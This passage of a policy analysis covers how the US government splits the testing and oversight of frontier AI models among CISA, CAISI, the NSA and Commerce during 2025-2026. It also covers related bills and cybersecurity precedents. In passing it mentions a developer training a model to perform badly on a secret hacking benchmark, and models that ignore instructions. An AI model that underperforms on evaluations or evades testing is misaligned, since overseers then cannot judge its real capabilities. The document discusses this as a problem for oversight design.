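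The censorship complaint has some merit. An agency whose powers rest on trust in its technical judgement takes a risk when it starts judging which political statements are true, and CISA had widened this work under its second director, Jen Easterly. But the rumour work was a small part of the agency, and the cuts also fell on work that the administration calls core. The proposed 2027 budget would reduce critical infrastructure protection and the staff who deal with outside partners, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Senator Elissa Slotkin said it would also end a programme that had briefed Michigan and other states about a threat to water systems that July.

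An anonymous source familiar with Trump's thinking gave Axios a third explanation, that he associates CISA with Krebs and the 2020 election. This rests on one source, but it would explain why the cuts went so far beyond the rumour work. A fairer argument for shrinking the agency is that its record on private infrastructure was uncertain even before the cuts, as some experts told Axios. Nobody has measured how many attacks on utilities CISA prevented, but cutting staff won't produce that evidence.

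Axios put the proposed cut for 2027 at up to $707 million and 766 full-time jobs, while MeriTalk put it at $385 million and about 867 positions. They may have measured from different starting points.

The totals leave out some of the damage. An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom to contact at CISA with threat information, almost the same complaint GAO had heard from companies in 2008. CISA did not replace its chief AI officer after she left in 2025. It was responsible for warning power companies and hospitals about Mythos's hacking abilities, but other agencies received early access to the model and CISA at first could not try it. People close to the response said that CISA had little influence over it. In May 2026, press reports revealed that CISA had also left access keys to several government functions exposed.

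### Rebuilding without a director

By the summer the administration had changed direction. In June Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, promised to fill about 600 CISA jobs. In September Nick Andersen, the acting director, told reporters that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). On 25 November the White House set out a wider plan in *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026). CISA had added more than 200 people in essential roles and expected over 400 more, and the usual limits on its hiring no longer applied.

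MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* pointed out that the White House didn't explain how this would change the agency's overall size. Even if nobody else leaves, 600 new people would replace at most about 60 percent of those who left. The new staff also won't have their predecessors' contacts and experience. Representative James Walkinshaw doubts that many former staff will return after officials publicly criticised the agency and pushed people out.

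CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Easterly left in January 2025. Sean Plankey, Trump's first choice, withdrew in April 2026 after his nomination stalled. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February and has won praise for his leadership, but the law limits how long he can serve in that role. By early November he was nearing that limit, and lawmakers and officials were pushing to keep him (Starks 2026, *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*).

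Trump instead nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, a data analysis company. At his hearing on 19 November, LoSapio would not commit to asking for more money or staff before studying the agency's gaps. That is a defensible answer from an outsider, and he was right that more spending doesn't guarantee more security. But he also denied that the storming of the Capitol on 6 January 2021 was an attack, and Senator Richard Blumenthal said the remarks disqualified him. The hearing lasted less than an hour, and CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* reports that he and the senators spent little of it on his plans for the agency.

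Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (2026). The Senate can still confirm a nominee despite a hold, but doing so takes time that the leadership may not have before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

### The sharing act on short extensions

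The 2015 sharing act was written to expire after ten years, and it did so on 30 September 2025, during the funding dispute that shut down much of the government. Congress revived it, let it lapse again early in 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026. A temporary funding law has since extended it to 11 December 2026. The same law extended the statute behind EINSTEIN to that date, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*.

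Few members of Congress oppose the act itself. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Rand Paul, the chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, as the main obstacle to a long renewal, because he wants to add provisions on free speech. The dispute over CISA's election work has therefore delayed the long renewal of a law that lets one bank warn another about malicious software.

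The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders in November to keep that provision. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate had not begun debating its own version, after a procedural vote failed in July over unrelated matters. The associations argue that AI tools now find and exploit weaknesses so fast that defenders need legal certainty to keep up. Nobody seems to have measured how much sharing stopped during the two lapses. Companies made little use of the DHS portal, so the effect there may have been small. Sharing between companies probably suffered more, because cautious lawyers would tell their clients to wait.

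Congress has been more willing than the administration to pay for CISA. The homeland security bill for 2027, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on 12 November, would give CISA about $2.68 billion, according to MeriTalk. That is $77 million more than in 2026 but less than the roughly $3 billion of 2025. The committee proposed more than $60 million for hiring into critical positions, at least ten regional offices, and a cybersecurity adviser for every state and territory. It also set aside at least $5 million to test civilian agencies' defences with AI. The bill was still a proposal at the end of November, and the government's temporary funding runs out on 11 December, the day the sharing act expires.

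## 2023 to 2026: AI testing is divided between Commerce and the NSA

In the autumn of 2023 the government announced two AI centres about five weeks apart, one at the NSA and the other in the Commerce Department. In September General Nakasone, who still ran the NSA, announced its AI Security Center, which would help the military and its suppliers use AI securely, partly by protecting models from theft and tampering. On 1 November, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute. NIST, which is part of Commerce, would run the institute, which would test frontier models, the most capable at the time, for dangerous abilities.

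The two centres had little reason to compete at first, because the NSA's dealt mostly with attacks on AI systems, while the institute studied the harm those systems could do to people. But a model that can hack concerns both. Testing whether a model can break into a power company requires a realistic network for it to attack and someone who can tell whether an attack succeeded through skill or luck. Many of the people with that expertise work for the NSA, and much of what they know is classified.

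### The 2024 division of labour

The institute could not require developers to submit models, so in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, but did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public reporting on the testing.

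In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that divided AI testing by subject and by whether the tests were classified. The institute, a civilian body, became the companies' main contact in the government and led the unclassified tests, including tests of whether models could hack or help with biological or chemical weapons. The NSA's centre would build the capacity to run classified tests of models' hacking ability. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, took on testing for nuclear and radiological risks.

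The following month the institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired it, and the first members included the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten Energy Department laboratories. They would jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

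The arrangement let a civilian agency lead and borrow expertise, but depended on a presidential memorandum and on agreements that companies could leave. Congress had passed no law giving the institute its role, and the chairman of a taskforce can't order the NSA to share a result.

### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute survived. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped "safety", but much of the work continued. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer, for its July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that the centre was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. CAISI also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May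 2026.

CAISI was small, but many people in Washington rated its technical staff highly. The staff included Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on alignment (making models do what people intend). According to Transformer, the centre's problem was that nobody in the government or the companies was legally required to listen to it.

It also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned a few months later.

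### Mythos and the dispute over testing

Anthropic also announced Mythos in April. Treasury Secretary Bessent met the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to Horizon Launchpad. Treasury had done little on AI policy until then, but the banks it looks after would be obvious targets for anyone with a similar model.

CAISI's role seemed to be growing in May, when it reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. But that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the new agreements, without explaining why.

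By then, spy agencies and Commerce were arguing over the proposed evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* cited several anonymous sources, some of whom expected the NSA to run classified tests of models that companies volunteered. They also warned that the plans were changing quickly.

The case for involving the NSA was strong. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could hack. He also wanted Commerce involved. The NSA could have early access without being the lead agency, and the 2024 memorandum had already given it a share of the testing without making it the companies' main contact.

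OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this, since foreign customers may not like an American spy agency examining its models before they get access. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises technology companies, said foreign developers could face a similar problem, because their own governments might object to their giving models to the NSA for classified tests.

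EDUCAUSE reports in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* that a draft of the order would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release, and that the White House cut this to 30 after industry representatives complained about delays. But Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed order nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The two accounts may refer to different drafts.

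### Who decides under the June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gives Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how well AI models can hack. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

The order gives the final decision on the threshold to the NSA's director, now General Joshua Rudd. He has to consult the national cyber director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and other Pentagon officials, but the order doesn't require him to consult Commerce. The three agencies consult NIST's director, among others, when they design the scheme. The order never mentions CAISI.

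The order's wording leaves some doubt about who decides whether an individual model is covered. "Such a determination" follows a clause about the threshold, so a strict reader could say that the director only sets the threshold. Another clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model is covered, without naming an agency. Horizon Launchpad and Ropes & Gray both read the order as having the director decide on individual models too. The White House probably intended this, since the order assigns the job to no one else.

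The order provides for a voluntary scheme that works roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and use it to find their own weaknesses.
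4. The developer releases the model to those partners, and to the public when it chooses.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, so the government could have it for much longer than the public realises. If the partners then used it for a month, the public would get it about two months after the government did.

The government cannot use the order to stop a release. The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit, and it doesn't specify what happens if testers find something alarming late in the 30-day testing period. The Congressional Research Service also notes that a major developer might decline to take part, that the secret criteria might be too narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the danger.

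Keeping the threshold secret also means that developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, as Ropes & Gray points out, and that the public can't comment on it as it usually could on a federal standard. There are reasonable grounds for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because it may contain real weaknesses in real systems, and a developer who had seen the questions could train a model to do badly on them. Those reasons apply less to the threshold, which could be a single score that would probably reveal little if published without the questions.

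### What CISA, Treasury and CAISI may do

CISA helps design the benchmark and the voluntary scheme, but most of its work under the order is defensive. It had 30 days to issue directives to speed up the protection of civilian agencies and to expand programmes that supply them with AI tools for defence. It also has to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. That is a lot of work for an agency that had lost about a third of its staff.

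The order gives Treasury a task that seems to belong to CISA. Treasury must set up a clearinghouse, with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteer, to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and get patches to the people who need them. If two companies' AI tools find the same flaw in a hospital's software, the clearinghouse should keep the companies from duplicating each other's work. CISA and the NSA have only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, and that a central store of sensitive model details and threat data could attract hackers.

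The order leaves CAISI's existing agreements alone, so CAISI can still do whatever a company agrees to. NIST also continued to build evaluations publicly. Kelley (2026) reported on 27 July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A model can't have memorised the answers to questions its developer has never seen, so a civilian body can run a useful test without classified material.

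Trump signed a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on 5 June. It directs the NSA's AI Security Center to work with willing companies on protecting their technology. Horizon Launchpad says this could include joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff, stronger data centre security and defence against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The Energy Department got several assignments, mostly on computing and scientific uses. The memorandum doesn't mention Commerce.

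The same memorandum calls for the most advanced models to be widely available to people in national security. Horizon Launchpad reports that the AI Security Center was already advising on how to run leading commercial models on the most secret networks. The NSA therefore has an interest both in using the models it tests and in knowing whether they are dangerous. That may make it a more knowledgeable tester, but it also gives the agency a reason to want a model that hacks well.

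### Blocking models with export controls

Within weeks of signing an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models, the administration blocked two of them, Anthropic's Mythos and a related model, Fable. Commerce did this through export controls, the rules on selling sensitive technology abroad, which usually apply to products like advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service says the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

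CAISI is in the same department but had little to do with the decision. Its staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the President, including Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, and CAISI again had little to do with the process.

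The episode casts doubt on whether the June scheme is really voluntary. Ropes & Gray had predicted that participation might become expected as more companies joined. A developer that had watched Anthropic lose access to its own product had a more urgent reason to cooperate. Commerce, which the June order had pushed aside, held the government's strongest power over AI companies, but the department's technical experts did not decide how to use it.

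### CAISI stops publishing

In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to the national cyber director and the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had shown businesses the security problems in Chinese models. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish it.

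Budd's letter is useful evidence because he supported the June order's aims and the NSA's part in them. He objected to losing a public source of information. Press reports gave national security as the reason for the new restrictions, and a detailed report on how a model broke into a system could help an attacker. But CAISI could leave those details out, and it's hard to see how comparing a Chinese model with American ones would endanger anyone.

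By August, members of Congress were asking about the halt. The reports had not resumed by 8 November, when ABC News published *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation of the centre. On 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI was renamed again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still had no permanent leader, and NIST's head was also its acting director.

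Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump might bring the centre more attention and money. The critics' worry is harder to settle while the reports stay secret, because outsiders can't compare the testers' findings with the White House's account of them.

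### CAISI and its British counterpart

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work with much more money. Transformer put CAISI's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, consisting of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It reported that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The ABC News report put CAISI's funds at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, and they differ mainly because Transformer counted the loan.

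Transformer also reported that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that CAISI is producing less than the British institute, though companies may be leaving out findings that the American government wants kept secret.

The British institute has no power to regulate either, and money isn't the whole explanation. It also has better connections inside its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 it gained some intelligence expertise by hiring a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, as interim director. CAISI can hire people too, but the White House dismissed a director with industry experience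 after four days.

### The framework nobody outside has seen

The June order required the voluntary scheme by 1 August, and the White House finalised it that month. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Outsiders therefore knew what the order had asked for, but not what the government had offered companies or promised to do with their models.

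In late August, the NSA's deputy director wanted the agency to have access to "all" models but didn't say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta. The order provides for access only to covered models. The NSA has a practical reason to want more, since it can't know whether a model crosses the threshold until someone tests it, and a developer's own estimate could be wrong. But if the agency tested every model, the threshold would no longer limit its access and would only determine which models go through the partner stage.

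Nobody has publicly settled how CAISI's agreements fit with this scheme. A company might have to give the same model to CAISI and the NSA under separate arrangements with different secrecy rules. According to Horizon Launchpad, NSA staff were still working with CAISI on evaluations in June. Officials reportedly planned a "crucial" part for CAISI in further voluntary standards that the White House was discussing in July, but neither report describes that part.

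### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that he chose Clayton to lead it. The other three leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Commerce has none of the four posts. The force reports to Trump and Wiles.

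The announcement came days after the heads of the largest AI companies went to the White House and signed a voluntary accord that Trump described as self-policing. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept to it.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives the fullest account of the force's charter, though it relies on other media reports. The members have 120 days to report on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. They are also supposed to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around a system's safeguards. The report is due between early February and early March 2027, depending on whether the 120 days began with Trump's announcement or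 with the formal creation of the force, which the White House had confirmed by 8 November.

Putting the intelligence chief in charge may not settle the argument between the spy agencies and Commerce, because Clayton might recommend something quite different from an NSA-run scheme. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, in Trump's first term. He has pointed to that agency and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk, and both are civilian regulators that publish their rules. The force also has no power of its own over companies. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

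The renaming order leaves the definition of "super intelligence" open. According to the Tribune's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI*, the term for now has the same legal definition as artificial intelligence, and the President's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. A narrower definition could change which systems a future law covers.

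### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to divide the work. The main difference is between bills that would make CAISI permanent and one that would give the NSA power over releases.

| Proposal | Who sets the terms | Who examines models | Can the government hold up a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June, in force | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the NSA's director deciding the threshold | The government, with the NSA central | No |
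| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, by agreement with developers | CAISI | No |
| Great American AI Act, a draft | CAISI, moved out of NIST but still in Commerce | Private auditors that CAISI licenses | No, though a developer must have an auditor |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce, coordinating with the Pentagon and the NSA | The NSA | Yes, normally for up to 60 days |

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee worked on at the end of June, is the most modest of the proposals. It would write CAISI's existing work into law, so that a president could not abolish the centre by memorandum, and would authorise $20 million for it. Supporters wanted more, but a House rule limited them to a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do roughly what it does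 now, "maybe a little bit better". A permanent legal basis might also help CAISI recruit, but wouldn't oblige anyone to act on its findings.

The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it out of Commerce to the Energy, State or Defense departments. They worry that a department whose main purpose is economic growth might be reluctant to report that an American product is dangerous. A civilian lead can have conflicting missions too. Commerce's reputation has also suffered over its licensing of AI chips for China, which Democrats in Congress plan to investigate.

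Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted the larger Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license private organisations to audit models. A developer would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice. The draft stalled because most Democrats thought it would override state AI laws too broadly. Obernolte and Trahan have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

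Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA a covered model before releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would check whether the model could hack or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which would extend its remit well beyond its usual expertise. Each review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30.

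Commerce would write the regulations under this bill, but a developer generally could not release a model until it had carried out the NSA's recommendations. This would give the NSA much more power over private companies than the 1984 directive, which let it only advise them. One good check on this power is that the developer can go ahead if the government misses its deadline, which prevents the NSA from blocking a model by delaying. But if the agency were understaffed and several models arrived together, the deadline could let dangerous ones through unexamined.

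Gottheimer disagrees with the Great American AI Act about private testers. He says they can help developers but lack the capacity or security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about classified hacking tests. For other risks, such as a model that ignores instructions, private testers may know as much as anyone in government, and CAISI has recruited from the industry.

None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and Democrats then take control of both chambers. Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when companies use AI systems to build new models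 with little human involvement. It would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

The new Congress also has to decide which of its committees will lead on AI. The Science Committee handled the bill for CAISI, while the American AI Security Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea because they want to keep the subject for themselves.

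## How far the cybersecurity case carries over to AI

The table compares civilian federal networks at three dates with frontier AI at the end of November 2026. By 1988 the Computer Security Act was in force, by 2010 DHS and the Defense Department had signed their memorandum, and by 2016 Congress had written DHS's powers into law.

| Function | Networks, 1988 | Networks, 2010 | Networks, 2016 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
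|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | NIST wrote them, Commerce issued them | The same, plus DHS for agencies' operations centres | NIST and Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a secret benchmark; the NSA's director decides the threshold |
| Inspect | Each agency and its inspector general | DHS, through EINSTEIN and compliance checks | DHS, with EINSTEIN compulsory | The NSA centrally, and CAISI under its own agreements, if the developer volunteers |
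| Receive and share information | No government-wide centre | DHS's operations centre | DHS's centre and portal | Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws; CAISI as a contact for developers |
| Order fixes | Nobody, though the budget office could reject a plan | DHS, on the President's instruction | DHS, by statute | Nobody under the June order; Commerce can restrict access through export controls |
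| Respond to incidents | The affected agency | The affected agency, with US-CERT's help | The affected agency, with DHS's help | The June order names no lead, so mostly the developer |

In ordering fixes and responding to incidents, AI oversight is roughly where civilian cybersecurity was in 1988, but standards are different. Congress gave responsibility for cybersecurity standards to a civilian body in 1987, and it stayed there, whereas the NSA's director makes the final decision on the threshold for AI. This brings back the risk that Dual_EC_DRBG exposed, because outsiders can't tell why he chose a particular threshold.

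Another difference is that DHS oversaw other government departments, while an AI overseer deals with private companies, over which neither DHS nor CISA ever had much power.

Several authors have drawn lessons for AI from cybersecurity, though mostly from parts of its history other than the NSA and DHS contest. Frazier's argument about the White House cyber office comes closest to it. Baker, who has held senior posts at both the NSA and DHS, looks at security standards and testing in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* and calls them a partial success at best. Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, is more hopeful in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, where she credits cybersecurity's progress to adaptable standards. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025), a paper on AI governance, presents CISA as a model for overseeing military AI, but it relies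 on a description of CISA's role and doesn't examine how well the agency performed it. The table and all comparisons below that are not attributed to an author are original analysis.

### Does a weak civilian agency lead in name only?

DHS's own record is the best evidence that a lead agency needs the power to give orders. In 2008 DHS's US-CERT could only advise agencies to install a patch. From 2015 DHS could order them to, and agencies fixed nearly all of the critical weaknesses that had been open longest. DHS had the same mission and many of the same difficulties in both periods, so the new power probably explains much of the change.

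CAISI looks more like the US-CERT of 2008. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the companies whose models it tests (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Computing power matters because a tester may have to run a model through the same attack hundreds of times to learn how often the attack succeeds.

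"In name only" is too strong. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This access is valuable because a test of the ordinary version may measure how often a model refuses to hack and miss how well it can. Companies gave CAISI this access without any legal duty to do so, but CAISI couldn't make anyone act on the results.

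DHS's directives are weak evidence of whether a civilian body could order OpenAI to fix a model. The directives worked on agencies that answer to the same President as DHS does, but a company, unlike an agency, can take its overseer to court or move its business abroad.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether CAISI should be able to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares their proposals from June 2026. Under OpenAI's plan, the government's evaluator could not block a release. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, is based on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. A power to block would make CAISI's findings matter, but it would also make mistakes by its small, overworked team more harmful.

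The closest precedent for testing a product before its release is the Orange Book, which lies outside DHS's history. The name was a nickname for the criteria the Defense Department used from the 1980s to grade the security of commercial computer systems. The NSA's computer security centre did the grading. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts that the government and vendors both invested heavily in the scheme, then largely abandoned it and the theory of security behind it. Evaluations were so slow that a vendor could be selling a new version before the old one had its grade. AI developers release models much faster than anyone released operating systems in the 1980s.

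NIST and the NSA later ran a joint programme for testing security products, the National Information Assurance Partnership. The 2003 cyberspace strategy called for a review of whether the programme was doing enough about flaws in commercial software, and the Institute for Defense Analyses carried it out. The NSA now manages the programme, and NIST mostly helps to approve the laboratories. In this case, a shared lead passed to the agency with more expertise, but the programme's main customers are national security systems, where the NSA would be expected to lead.

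The Orange Book suggests that an agency with staff, money and power can still fail if its test takes too long or measures the wrong thing.

### Does a spy agency lose the trust it needs?

The NSA's history gives people plenty of reasons to distrust it, from the bulk collection of phone records to Dual_EC_DRBG. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, argues that the June order gives people few ways to overcome that distrust. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. For drug approvals and vehicle safety, she notes, the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. She also expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them.

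Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that CAISI, as a civilian body, could share its findings with the public and other researchers. Analysts thought it was unlikely to keep doing so if security agencies gained more control.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI the government's primary institution for frontier AI safety. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes that the plan came out in the same week as the June order. Preferring CAISI doesn't mean OpenAI would refuse the NSA, since a company that wants military and intelligence customers has a reason to get along with the agency. OpenAI had already offered its most advanced models to vetted users at all levels of government, according to Gold.

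Hardly any companies sent data to the DHS portal, even though a civilian agency ran it. This is also evidence that trust in the recipient doesn't decide whether companies cooperate.

With AI, developers' fear of the government may matter more than their trust in it. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the government's growing control of AI, Leicht says he thinks no sensible developer will release a frontier model without asking first, now that Anthropic has faced export controls. If he's right, developers will submit their models to the NSA whether or not they trust it.

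Distrust would then affect what companies leave out. The government can easily tell whether a company has handed over a model, but it can't easily tell whether the company has mentioned that an earlier version behaved strangely in training or that an employee doubts the safeguards. Testers depend on people volunteering such information, and people may volunteer less to an agency they fear.

The cybersecurity history suggests that a spy agency could probably get models from the few companies that build them. It would find it harder to get those companies to be candid, or to convince the public and foreign governments that its verdicts are honest.

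Some experts would accept that tradeoff. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls using the intelligence community to assess models in advance "directionally right" because the government needs an early view, classified where appropriate, of what the laboratories are finding.

### Can an agency judge a capability it wants to use?

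The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for years because the flaw was useful. An agency that wants to hack with AI models might judge them with the same bias. The NSA's director, who decides the threshold, also leads Cyber Command, whose first AI officer, Novotny, is responsible for bringing AI into both attack and defence. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* quotes Novotny as saying that the military's purpose, at some scale, is "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous". He was defending the risks of military missions, and he said that existing rules already cover the protection of hospitals and schools. He works for the director, but there's no sign that he helps set the threshold.

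The analogy with software flaws has an important limit, because the NSA loses little when the government holds back an AI model and may even gain a lead over everyone else. The agency can keep using its copy of the model, whereas telling Microsoft about a flaw leads to a patch that makes the agency's own tool useless.

*The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) describes how Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos Preview and other models to find about 270 security bugs in its Firefox browser. Once Mozilla fixes a bug, no spy agency can exploit it. An agency with its own collection of secret browser flaws would therefore have a reason to want companies like Mozilla to get such models later. This bias could make it too slow to release a dangerous model to defenders, whereas people who worry about the NSA's interest in hacking tend to expect it to be too lenient. Leicht predicts a related problem,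 in which officials drag out a model's evaluation rather than forbid its release.

The NSA's missions do conflict in the AI case, but no one can predict from that which way the agency will err. There is no public evidence that it has misjudged a model, and there could hardly be any, since the threshold and the results are secret.

Every other possible judge of AI models also has an interest in the outcome. Commerce promotes American business, and the developers want revenue. The NSA at least knows a great deal about hacking, and its 2020 warning about a Windows flaw showed that it sometimes chooses defence over offence. One remedy is to let the NSA test models and have somebody else check its work.

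The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside the agency has the expertise and access to catch an error. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model.

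These centres already have secure buildings and Defense Department contracts, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. They do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a technical mistake, but they'd be in a weaker position to challenge a decision that suited their sponsor.

### Britain put its cyber defenders inside GCHQ

Britain put its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, in charge of civilian cybersecurity, a choice that Congress and successive presidents avoided. In October 2016 it opened the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as part of GCHQ, combining the agency's defensive arm with the national incident team and staff from other bodies. Three years earlier, Snowden's documents had revealed that GCHQ was intercepting Internet cables in bulk. A surveillance scandal therefore doesn't make it politically impossible for an intelligence agency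 to lead on civilian cybersecurity, at least in a country with a different constitution from America's and less public suspicion of its spies.

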